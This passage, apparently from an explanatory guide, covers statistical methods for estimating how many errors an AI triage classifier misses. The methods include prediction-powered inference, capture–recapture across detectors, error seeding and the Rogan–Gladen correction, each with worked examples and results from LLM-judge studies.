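Metzger also tested a better risk score, the average quality rating from three strong models that saw no human translation. Reviewing the worst-rated 10% of the sample would have caught 81.6% of the major errors. That figure is probably too high, because the same three models also served on the panel that decided what counted as an error. He reports that this score was still the best he tested when judged against his own labels.

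### Combining scores with verdicts

The scores can also enter the estimate itself. In prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer adds up the classifier's predicted probabilities for all outputs, then uses the graded sample to correct the sum. A verdict is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output:

estimated missed errors = sum of scores over all unflagged outputs + sum over graded outputs of (verdict − score) / chance of selection

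If the scores added up to 800 but there were 500 missed errors, the correction would average −300. The estimate is unbiased however wrong the scores are, for the same reason as before. Its precision depends on how much the differences between verdicts and scores vary. With well-calibrated scores and a simple random sample, the method reduces the squared standard error by a fraction R², the share of the variation in the verdicts that the scores explain.

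For the missed errors in the running example, that share is tiny. If each unflagged output's score were its band's true error rate, R² would be 0.9%, and the standard error for 3,000 random reviews would fall from 404 to 402. Even in the top band, outputs with and without errors would have the same score, 0.015. Halving the number of reviews would require an R² of 50%. Many of the errors would need scores near 1, and almost everything else would need scores near 0, but a triage classifier has already flagged the outputs with high scores.

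The same scores appear much more useful on the whole set. With the flagged outputs included at their rate of 22.5%, R² is about 20%, which would make each random review worth about 1.25 reviews. A developer that measured the benefit on all its outputs would therefore overestimate the gain below the threshold, where most of it disappears.

Uninformative scores can make the estimate less precise. If the classifier gave a score of 0.1 to a random one in twenty unflagged outputs and zero to the rest, the standard error would rise from 404 to about 560, because the correction would have to cancel random noise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++ that adjusts how much the predictions contribute, and its best setting for useless scores is to ignore them.

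*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) used the language model Qwen2.5-7B to predict human ratings of AI answers, with people rating about 10% of the items. The study measured effective sample size, which is the number of ordinary human ratings that would give the same precision. The raw predictions raised it by 2% on the HelpSteer2 data set and lowered it by 40% on the coding part of HelpSteer3. After the study improved the predictions with extra human ratings, choosing items by where the model was expected to fail changed the effective sample size by only −1% and +1% compared with choosing them evenly.

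Farahat simulated audits of 300 to 1,200 postings and compared estimates with and without the model's labels. When reviews were divided among groups according to their size, adding the original labels made the estimated effect on remote jobs no more precise than the audit alone. The labels did improve precision when he used them to decide which postings to read. With the improved labels, which caught 72% of remote jobs instead of 45%, the combined estimate was as precise as an audit alone with about 1.8 times as many postings. But 13% of the postings were remote, more than 250 times the rate of missed errors in the running example.

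*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a model's ratings can be useful without agreeing closely with human ones. This is right about bias, which the graded sample corrects. But several analyses cited in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) stress that the reduction in human reviews still depends on the correlation between the model's ratings and human ones.

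Another approach is to assume more about the classifier. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a language model's failure rate by modelling how often an AI judge catches failures and how often it raises false alarms, with limits on both rates learned from data. This reduced variance most when human labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias. In a band where graders have found no errors, though, the estimate would depend largely on those limits.

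### Letting the scores choose each review

Active sampling gives an output a higher chance of selection the more its review is likely to reduce the estimate's uncertainty. *Metric Match* (2026) describes this as a form of importance sampling. For an estimate of missed errors, the ideal chance is roughly proportional to the square root of the probability that the output contains an error, so active sampling is Neyman allocation with a separate band for every score. Active statistical inference, introduced by Zrnic and Candès in 2024, combines active sampling with the correction from prediction-powered inference. If the classifier provides no usable probability, a language model's stated confidence can guide selection, as in a 2025 method by Gligorić and colleagues.

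The selection has to stay random. In active learning, a way of training classifiers, the developer picks the outputs the model is least sure about. That can improve the classifier, but it gives the other outputs no chance of selection.

Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, applied unequal sampling to document searches. A model ranks all the documents, and the system draws a batch at random with a chance proportional to log(N / rank), where N is the number of documents. In a ranking of 6,000, the top document is about 13 times as likely to be drawn as the one in the middle. Reviewers judge the batch, the model learns from their verdicts and ranks everything again, and the system draws another batch. A document's overall chance of selection is one minus the chance that every draw so far has missed it:

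π = 1 − product over batches of (1 − p)^b

Here p is the document's chance of being selected in a single draw, and b is the number of draws in the batch. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator uses the relevant documents found so far to estimate how many there are in total, and the search stops when it seems to have found the required share.

Li and Kanoulas tested this sampling method on 30 medical literature reviews, which averaged about 6,300 documents each. When the target was to find everything, reviewers read 62.5% of the documents and found 99.9% of the relevant ones. If they instead read from the top down and stopped when relevant documents became scarce, they found 99.8% after reading 29.1%, but this approach gives no estimate of how many remain. Top-down reading found every relevant document after 40% of the collection. At that point, the sampling method had found 85%, and its estimate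 of the total number of relevant documents was off by about 10%.

With lower targets, the method tended to underestimate the total and stop too soon. For a target of 80%, it reached an average recall of 78.7% and met the target in 37% of the reviews. Li and Kanoulas attribute the underestimates mainly to the scarcity of relevant documents, but the bias that Lewis and colleagues demonstrated in stopping rules probably contributes too. Li and Kanoulas add one standard error to the estimate before comparing it with the target, which only partly solves the problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) addresses the same issue in AI evaluation with intervals designed to remain valid even if the auditor checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good enough.

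The method did worst where relevant documents were rarest. In a collection of about 686,000 emails from the energy company Enron, about 0.15% were relevant to each of two test topics. Li and Kanoulas didn't have enough computer memory to process the collection at once, so they divided it into groups of 1,000 emails and trained a new ranking model for each. A group contained one or two relevant emails on average, too few to learn from. When the target was to find 80% of the relevant emails, reviewers read 79% of the collection and found 68% of the relevant ones, fewer than they would have found by reading the same number at random.

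## Inferring missed errors from the overlap between detectors

Random sampling finds few missed errors because graders spend most of their reviews on correct outputs. A second detector, such as another AI model with its own instructions, can find many more for the same effort. If it works independently of the first, graders can also use the overlap between the two to estimate how many errors both missed. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture. To estimate the size of a fish population, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

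In 1975, the mathematician George Pólya applied the idea to proofreading. Suppose one proofreader finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same. If the first finds a share p of all errors and the second independently finds a share q, then both find a share p × q. The unknown shares cancel:

a × b / c = (p × total) × (q × total) / (p × q × total) = total

Klazar (2026), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that this estimate is usually close when there are many errors and the proofreaders really are independent.

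In the running example, suppose a second detector finds 4,000 of the 5,000 errors, including 3,600 of the 4,500 that the classifier caught. The estimated total is 4,500 × 4,000 / 3,600, or 5,000. Together the detectors have found 4,900 errors, so 100 remain. The classifier caught 3,600 of the 4,000 errors the second detector found, so its estimated recall is 90%.

Suppose the second detector also flags 20,000 outputs, 5,000 of which the classifier had already flagged, leaving graders 15,000 more to read. If the detectors are independent, the standard error of the estimated total would be only about 12 errors. The random audit described earlier needed 25,500 reviews just to show that recall was at least 85%. Capture–recapture appears to require far less reviewing, but only because it assumes independence, which random sampling does not need.

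With small counts, a × b / c tends to be too high, and it is undefined if the detectors share no errors. Chapman's version from 1951 largely corrects this:

estimated total = (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

If two audits of a small benchmark find 10 and 8 faulty questions with 2 in common, the original formula gives 40 and Chapman's gives 32. The standard error is still about 11, so the correction does not make up for the small overlap. In the running example, both formulas give 5,000.

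### Counting the overlap among confirmed errors

The formula applies to errors, not flags. In the example, the two detectors each flag 20,000 outputs and share 5,000, so using flags would give 80,000 errors, 16 times the true number. Graders have to check what each detector flagged and record which detectors flagged each confirmed error. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) makes the same point about factory inspectors, for whom capture–recapture requires separate counts of the defects found by only the first inspector, only the second, and both.

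Running a second detector over everything is also not enough if graders still read only the classifier's flagged set. They would confirm 3,600 of the second detector's errors, all of which the classifier had also caught. Both b and c would be 3,600, and the estimate would be 4,500 × 3,600 / 3,600, or 4,500. The calculation always returns the classifier's own count, and therefore a recall of 100%. The 400 errors that only the second detector found carry the information about the classifier's misses, but graders would not have confirmed them.

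### How shared blind spots hide errors

Now suppose the detectors still find 4,500 and 4,000 errors but have 3,900 in common. The estimated total falls to 4,615. Together they found 4,600 different errors, so the estimate implies that 15 remain, when 400 actually do. The classifier's recall appears to be 97.5% instead of 90%.

These counts could arise if 385 errors were invisible to both detectors and the detectors were independent on the other 4,615. The formula would then give the correct number of visible errors and leave out the rest. An error might be invisible because both models learned the same false fact, or because recognising it requires a file that neither can open.

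More generally, if r is the share of errors that both detectors find, the estimate is the true total multiplied by p × q / r. Errors that are hard for one detector are often hard for the other, which makes r larger than p × q and the estimate too low. The table shows the effect of different correlations when the detectors still find 4,500 and 4,000 errors.

| Correlation between the detectors' misses | Errors both find | Errors neither finds | Estimate of errors neither finds |
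|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.07 | 3,642 | 142 | 84 |
| 0.21 | 3,726 | 226 | 57 |
| 0.50 | 3,900 | 400 | 15 |
| 0.56 | 3,936 | 436 | 9 |

The estimate of unseen errors falls as their true number rises. Strong agreement between two detectors is therefore poor evidence that few errors remain.

Three of those correlations come from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which language models chose the better of two responses and their choices were compared with trusted labels. Among ten judges (five open-weight models, each with two prompt styles), the average correlation between errors was 0.21. By the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation), ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

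More capable judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between a frontier model's errors and an open-weight model's was only 0.07, so a weaker model may make a better second detector than another strong one. These judges picked between two responses rather than looking for rare errors, so the figures are only a rough guide to triage.

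Hossain and colleagues cite common training data and similar training procedures as likely causes of shared errors, though their experiment does not identify the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Using a different kind of system may not reduce the overlap much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a commercial judge of another type.

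Tests with planted errors can measure how this affects the estimate, because the true total is known. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 programs, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Capture–recapture estimates a total of 102 from these counts, which implies that both models missed 17 errors, but they actually missed 65. The exact counts are uncertain because a program matched each review's findings to the planted errors, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

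*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in research papers and had six models look for them. Each model caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the errors. If their misses had been independent, the six together would have caught 99.3%, but they caught 83.3%. Some of the remaining 16.7% may not have been real errors. When the researchers checked 40 planted errors, they judged two invalid and five ambiguous, which could account for much of the gap if no model flagged such cases.

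### Separating errors by type

If the detectors share a difficulty that graders can identify, the developer can apply the formula separately to each type of error. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 errors are in long outputs, which both detectors handle badly:

| Outputs | Errors | Classifier finds | Second detector finds | Both find | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,800 | 4,000 |
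| Long | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Combined | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,000 | 3,900 | 4,615 |

The combined counts are the same as in the blind-spot example, but here the two separate estimates add up to the correct total. The detectors are independent within each row, and the combined estimate is wrong only because it mixes easy and hard errors. Separating the outputs would not help with the 385 invisible errors, because a type of error that neither detector ever finds adds nothing to any count.

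The developer sees only the counts 4,500, 4,000 and 3,900, which fit both explanations. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes this separation as one of the two main approaches to capture–recapture, the other being to add more detectors. The separation works if the developer has recorded everything that makes an error hard for both detectors.

### Adding a third detector

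With three detectors, A, B and C, graders can divide the confirmed errors into seven groups, according to which detectors found them. The eighth group, the errors nobody found, is still missing. A log-linear model describes how the sizes of these groups depend on each detector and on the associations between them. The usual version allows any two detectors to share blind spots but assumes that the association between A and B is equally strong among the errors C finds and the errors C misses. Under that assumption,

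errors nobody finds = (all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Take the detectors with 3,900 errors in common and 400 that neither finds. Suppose a third detector finds half of all the errors, regardless of what the other two found. It finds 200 of the 400, and the formula becomes

1,950 × 300 × 50 × 200 / (1,950 × 300 × 50) = 200

That answer is correct, but it would be wrong if the third detector also missed the 385 invisible errors and found half of the rest. It would then add only about 8 new errors, and the formula would give about 8 remaining errors when there are about 390. A third detector corrects the estimate only if it can find errors that the first two cannot, so a check that runs code or looks up citations may be more useful than a third language model reading the same text.

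Nobody can test the assumption with the data, because it concerns errors that nobody has found. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) illustrates how much the estimate depends on the assumption, using four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war. Together, the lists contain 4,400 different people. The American Bar Association's list has 1,528 names and Human Rights Watch's has 685, with 108 in common. If those two lists are independent, the estimate is 1,528 × 685 / 108, or about 9,690 deaths. The usual log-linear assumption for all four lists gives 16,941.

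They prefer the lower estimate because the two organisations interviewed refugees in similar places and did not try to exclude each other's witnesses. When they assumed that the odds of appearing on the first list were about 1.4 times as high for people on the second list as for others, the estimate rose to 12,942.

Applying the same correction to the running example would raise the estimate of unseen errors only from 15 to 22. Reaching the actual number, 400, requires an odds ratio of 26, because the classifier catches 3,900 and misses 100 of the errors the second detector finds, but catches 600 and misses 400 of the rest. A developer with only the two detectors' results would have no particular reason to try an odds ratio that large. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when nobody can justify the assumption behind it.

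### Latent-class models

A latent class is a group whose members nobody can identify directly. In capture–recapture, the classes might be easy and hard errors, and the model assumes that detectors find errors independently within each class. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues show that such a model needs at least twice as many detectors as classes, so two classes require at least four detectors. With fewer detectors, different estimates of the total number of errors can fit the same data equally well, and collecting more outputs does not show which is right.

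Other latent-class models treat "error" and "no error" as the hidden classes, so they don't need graders' verdicts. Hui and Walter introduced one in 1980 for medical tests. It applies two imperfect tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Each population supplies three independent proportions, for a total of six, and the model has six unknowns: the prevalence in each population, and the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of each test.

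An AI developer could use outputs from two different models as the two populations. The method would then require each detector to have the same recall and false-alarm rate on both models' outputs, an assumption that would fail if one model made subtler errors than the other. It also requires the detectors to be independent of each other among outputs with errors, and among correct ones.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method can combine verdicts from many judges, estimating separate error rates for each. It starts with a guess about which outputs are bad, often the majority vote. It then estimates how often each judge is wrong and uses those rates to revise the probability that each output is bad, giving more weight to more accurate judges. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

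Dawid and Skene's basic model also assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. If every judge passes the same 385 bad outputs, the model will treat nearly all of them as correct and overestimate every judge's recall. If the judges all wrongly flag the same 0.1% of a million outputs, the model may instead count about 1,000 correct outputs as errors, twice the number of errors the classifier missed. Graders can remove those false alarms, but only from the outputs they read.

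### Nine attempts to screen the same studies

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared how a lead reviewer, a team of four students and seven language model runs each screened the titles and abstracts of 1,131 records for relevant studies on the social meaning of gaze. In this comparison, a relevant study that a screener discarded corresponds to a missed error.

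The researchers had chosen four of the nine in advance: the lead reviewer, the student team, one run of GPT-5.4 and one of Gemini 3. They tried to get the full text of every record that at least one of these four kept. They read 859 full texts and confirmed 316 relevant studies. The best attempt found 83.9% of them.

The design guarantees that none of the 316 studies was missed by all nine attempts, because the researchers could confirm a study only if at least one of the four had kept it. That empty cell is therefore not evidence of whether the 209 records that all four discarded include eligible studies. In a later run, GPT-5.4 kept 13 of these records. The researchers rechecked the titles and abstracts and judged 11 clearly irrelevant, but could not rule out the other two. They did not assess the full texts, so whether those two are eligible remains unknown.

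The published overlaps make it possible to try capture–recapture on pairs of screeners:

| Pair | First finds | Second finds | Both find | Estimated relevant studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and an identical repeat run | 261 | 262 | 247 | 277 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 260 | 261 | 225 | 302 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 244 | 261 | 210 | 303 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 262 | 261 | 216 | 317 |
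| Lead reviewer and student team | 262 | 260 | 212 | 321 |

The first three estimates are certainly too low, since the researchers had already confirmed 316 relevant studies. The two GPT-5.4 runs gave the worst estimate, which implies that their combined results missed only about one study, when they missed at least 40. Running the same model twice produces some different decisions, but far too few for the runs to count as independent. The repeat run was also not one of the original four, so any relevant study that only it kept would not have been confirmed.

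The human pair came closest to independence. They missed six of the 316 studies, while their overlap implies that they missed about 11. The difference could be a few relevant studies among the records nobody read in full, but the estimate is too uncertain to establish that there are any. The lead reviewer also decided which full texts were relevant, so the same person's judgment affected both the screening and the confirmation. Reading a random sample of the 209 discarded records would have been a more direct check.

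### Pairing human reviewers with AI

People and AI often notice different problems. Nguyen and colleagues compared the official reviews of 70 machine-learning papers with comments from three AI review systems. On average, about 7 paragraphs per paper received comments from both people and AI, 9 from people alone, and 15 from AI alone. Human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues affecting the whole paper. AI comments more often concerned experiments, claims and mathematics.

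*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that language models asked for the limitations of cancer studies tended to give similar answers, while experts tended to name different limitations from one another. It is therefore probably better to pair an AI detector with a human reviewer than with a second AI.

Low overlap does not prove independence, though. If people concentrate on novelty and AI on calculations, they will share fewer errors than independent reviewers would, and the estimate will be too high. Suppose the two detectors in the running example divided the work so that together they found all 5,000 errors, and both found 3,500 of them. The formula would give 5,143, implying that 143 errors remained when none did. The paragraph counts from Nguyen and colleagues can't go into the formula either, because a comment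 may be a false alarm or a matter of taste.

Human reviewers may also be using AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that peer reviews of the same paper have come to overlap more, even when a detector flagged neither review as AI-written. It does not establish how much of that increase comes from AI use that the detector cannot recognise. A developer that wants independent human judgments would have to hide the classifier's scores and explanations from its graders and stop them from consulting a similar model.

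The developer can guarantee that the second detector is independent only by selecting items at random. The direct method described earlier is capture–recapture with a random sample of the whole set as the second detector, so it needs no assumption about blind spots as long as the graders recognise the errors in the sample.

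## Carrying recall over from planted errors and labelled test sets

Capture–recapture needs a second detector whose misses are independent of the first one's. A developer can do without the second detector by measuring the classifier's recall on errors it already knows about and assuming that recall is the same in live use. Then

missed errors = caught errors × (1 − recall) / recall

With 4,500 caught errors and a recall of 90%, that is 500 missed errors.

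### Planting errors

Programmers developed a version of this method called error seeding in the 1970s. Someone adds known bugs to a program, and a tester looks for bugs as usual without knowing which ones were planted. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and treats it as a form of capture–recapture, in which the planted bugs correspond to marked fish.

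In the report's example, a program has 80 real bugs and someone plants 20 more. The tester finds 25 bugs, 6 planted and 19 real. Recall on the planted bugs is 6 out of 20, or 30%, so the estimated number of real bugs is 19 / 0.3, or about 63. If 5 of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been exactly 80, and if 4 had been, it would have been 105.

In AI triage, the developer could take 200 outputs that careful reviewers have found correct, put one error into each, and run the classifier on them at its usual threshold. If it flags 180, recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's) of about 85% to 93%. With 4,500 caught errors, that means roughly 300 to 800 missed ones. Unlike a random audit, this gives the graders nothing extra to read, because the developer knows where the errors are.

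The saving depends on the planted errors being representative of the real ones. According to *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013), the discovery rate for planted faults represents the whole test only if this condition holds. If real errors are subtler and the classifier catches only 60% of them, the 4,500 caught errors imply 3,000 missed ones, not 500. Planting 2,000 errors instead of 200 would narrow the interval around the 90% estimate but would not correct its bias.

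### Recall for different kinds of planted error

Recent experiments with language models show that measured recall depends heavily on which errors the experimenters plant. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the best configuration was OpenAIReview, an open-source review system, running on GPT-5.5. It caught 71.6% of the planted errors overall, but its recall ranged from 47% to 85% by type of error. The third column applies each recall to the 4,500 caught errors in the running example.

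| Planted error | Recall, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | Missed errors implied by 4,500 caught | Recall, Reviewer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design or analysis | 85.2% | about 780 | 35.4% |
| False claim | 83.3% | about 900 | 28.1% |
| Broken reasoning | 70.0% | about 1,930 | 10.0% |
| Small change to a formula | 47.3% | about 5,010 | 18.8% |

The overall recall of 71.6% therefore depends on the mix of errors as well as the system. The hardest type of error also differs between systems. OpenAIReview did worst on small changes to formulas, while Reviewer3, a commercial system, did worst on broken reasoning, with a recall of 10%, though the interval runs from 0% to 33%.

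The language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote the errors, and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed those that looked like typing mistakes or contradicted nothing else in the paper. Nguyen and colleagues warn that models may plant mistakes that other models notice easily, so the measured recall may overstate recall on the errors that matter most to experts. The editing can also leave traces. One replacement turned 5 × 10⁻⁶ into 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶, which a reviewer could flag as garbled without knowing the right value. A developer can test for such traces by making harmless edits in the same way and counting how many the classifier flags.

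Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts, leaving evidence in each manuscript that contradicted the error. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, wrote reviews and detected 12.1% of the errors. Adding a one-sentence instruction to cross-check numbers, figures and references raised detection to 22.2%. Each detected error represents about eight planted errors at the first rate and between four and five at the second. A measured recall therefore applies only to the combination of model, prompt and input used to measure it.

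Recall varied even more between error types here. Given only the text, Pixtral caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims and 36% of the altered numbers, while Qwen caught 28% and 1%. Neither model caught any of the reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose tables show it improving. Pixtral had also proposed the errors, which may explain part of its lead.

A low recall on planted errors can be more informative than a high one. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table of information that a person had extracted from ten documents. The model called the table accurate and suggested minor changes. The researchers then planted errors, and it caught 2 of 39:

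| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong publication date | 1 of 10 |
| Wrong type of policy objective | 0 of 7 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1 of 4 |
| Contents of columns or rows swapped | none |

It even cited page numbers as the source for some of the wrong entries. These were crude errors, so the model's approval of the original table was weak evidence that the table was sound. The 5% is not a guide to current systems, since the model dates from 2024 and had to check five documents per prompt. But a checker that misses crude errors will probably miss subtle ones too, and even one that catches crude errors may miss subtle ones.

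### Keeping the types apart

A developer can reduce the dependence on the mix by measuring recall separately for each type and having graders record the type of every error they confirm:

estimated total = sum over types of (caught errors of that type / recall for that type)

Suppose 150 of the 200 planted errors were obvious and the classifier flagged all of them, while 50 were subtle and it flagged 30. Pooled recall is 90%, but recall on the subtle errors is 60%. If graders find that 2,700 of the 4,500 caught errors are obvious and 1,800 are subtle, the estimated total is 2,700 + 1,800 / 0.6, or 5,700. The estimated number of missed errors is therefore 1,200, whereas using pooled recall would give 500. The developer doesn't need to know the mix of real errors in advance, because they can calculate it from the caught errors and the separate recalls.

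*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* includes models that group errors by difficulty, which assume that anyone who finds an error can assign it to the right category. Dividing the number of errors caught by recall gives an unstable estimate when recall is low. With a recall of 2%, one caught error counts as 50. If the classifier never flags wrong unit conversions, both the number caught and the recall are zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Planting these errors at least shows that the classifier misses them, but the calculation omits any type that nobody thought to plant.

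### Correcting the flag rate

A labelled test set contains correct outputs as well as errors. It therefore gives the false-positive rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the classifier flags, along with recall. With those two rates, a developer can estimate prevalence in live use without grading any live outputs. The flagged outputs consist of caught errors and false alarms, so

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

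Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 and now common in work on language models as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way.

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the running example, the classifier flags 2% of all outputs and 15,500 of the 995,000 correct ones, a false-positive rate of 1.56%. With 90% recall, the formula returns the true prevalence of 0.5%. Small mistakes in the false-positive rate change the answer drastically:

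| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Estimated errors per million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 1.56% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 1,100 |
| 2.1% | −0.1% | impossible |

False alarms outnumber caught errors by more than three to one, so the formula computes a small quantity as the difference between two larger ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval for the corrected estimate that includes the uncertainty in the test set. Let m₀ be the number of correct outputs in the test set and m₁ the number of errors, and write FPR for the false-positive rate. When the number of live outputs is very large, the squared standard error is approximately

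[(1 − prevalence)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / m₀ + prevalence² × recall × (1 − recall) / m₁] / (recall − FPR)²

With 1,000 correct outputs and 200 errors, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, nearly as large as the prevalence, and the second gives 0.012 points. To reduce the total to 0.05 points, the developer would need about 80,000 labelled correct outputs, more than all but the largest random audits considered earlier.

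The correction needs far fewer labels when the thing being counted is common. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. In one of their cases, the judge accepts 30% of answers, and about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval less than ten percentage points wide. They reduce the number further by first labelling ten correct and ten wrong answers, then collecting more of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. In the running example, nearly all the additional labels would go to correct outputs.

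If graders have read the whole flagged set, the developer doesn't need the Rogan–Gladen formula. A false-positive rate of 1.9% would leave only about 1,000 real errors among the 20,000 flagged outputs, but the graders have counted 4,500. Using that count, prevalence is 0.45% divided by recall, so recall is the only number the developer has to take from elsewhere. The formula is more useful for automated evaluations in which an AI judge's verdicts go straight into the results.

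### Error rates that change with the model

Lee and colleagues argue that the correction remains unbiased when the test set and the live outputs differ. This is true if they differ only in how common errors are, because recall depends only on the outputs with errors and the false-positive rate only on those without. If errors became twice as common but were just as hard to spot, both rates would stay the same.

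This is not true of every change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that the argument holds only if the judge's verdict depends solely on whether the answer is correct, and shows that the verdict can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In Fiedler's experiment, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged two other models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects. The table gives Youden's J, which here is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Guessing would score zero.

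| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 |

In biology, Mistral Large was useful for grading Qwen's answers but not clearly better than guessing on Gemma's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), so any error in those rates is multiplied by 1/J, which is almost 11 when J is 0.094. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models in biology, the corrected comparison ranked them in the wrong order, and its interval excluded the true value.

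The same reversal could happen in triage. Suppose a new model raises prevalence from 0.5% to 0.8%, but its errors are subtler and recall drops to 50%. The classifier would flag about 1.95% of the outputs, slightly fewer than before. With the classifier's old error rates, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.44%, and the developer would report an improvement.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and calculating an interval for the difference. If the interval excludes zero, sharing error rates between the models is unjustified. If it includes zero, sharing them may still be wrong, because the test set may be too small to reveal a difference. Either way, the developer has to label outputs from each model, so reusing the error rates saves much less work.

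Correcting with the wrong rates can be worse than not correcting. In one of Fiedler's simulations, J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and applying the same correction to both gave more biased results than using the judge's raw verdicts. PPI++, a refined version of prediction-powered inference, performed better because its labels came from the outputs of the model under evaluation. The equivalent in triage is grading a random sample of live outputs.

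### Adding up the classifier's probabilities

A developer can also skip the test set and use the triage scores. If the scores are calibrated, adding them up over the unflagged items gives the expected number of missed errors.

The scores have to be accurate on average to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. In the running example, the true error rate in the remainder is 0.051%. If the scores average just 0.1 percentage points too high, their sum over the 980,000 outputs is too high by 980 errors. The developer would then estimate 1,480 missed errors instead of 500, and a recall of 75% instead of 90%.

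Training can introduce much larger distortions. Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of errors and correct outputs so that it sees enough errors to learn from. If only 0.5% of outputs in real use are errors, such a classifier overstates the odds of an error about 200-fold unless the developer adjusts for the real prevalence. Without that adjustment, an output with a true error probability of 0.05% would score about 9%.

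Prediction-powered inference uses a random sample to correct the sum of the scores. Without that correction, the estimate includes the scores' full average error. Checking the average score in the remainder to within a standard error of 0.01 points would take about 51,000 random reviews.

Document reviewers have tried the uncorrected version because random samples are expensive when few documents are relevant. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, adapted a technique that survey statisticians call model-based estimation. An ordinary random audit is design-based, since its validity comes from the way the auditor draws the sample. Model-based estimation relies on a model being right about the items nobody sampled. In document review it works like this:

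1. Reviewers judge the documents that the software considers most likely to be relevant.
2. The software fits a model to their verdicts.
3. The model gives every document a probability of being relevant.
4. Estimated recall is the sum of the probabilities over the reviewed documents, divided by the sum over all documents.

The fourth step uses predicted probabilities even for the reviewed documents, although their true status is known. Yang and colleagues found that this gave substantially better results than using the actual count, because a systematic error in the model then affects both the numerator and the denominator. If the running example's scores were all twice the true probabilities, the actual count would give 4,500 / 5,500, or 82%, while the ratio of sums would give 9,000 / 10,000, the correct 90%. The ratio does not remove an error that adds the same amount to every score. With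 0.1 percentage points added to each, it gives 4,520 / 6,000, or 75%.

Yang and colleagues tested two stopping rules in 450 simulated searches of a news archive. One stopped the search when estimated recall reached the target, and the other stopped it when the lower end of a 95% interval reached the target. Averaged over five targets, both came closer to the target than the eight existing rules or variants they were compared with. Neither was very accurate, though. For a target of 90%, the root-mean-square gap between target and achieved recall was about 22 percentage points with the first rule and 14 with the second.

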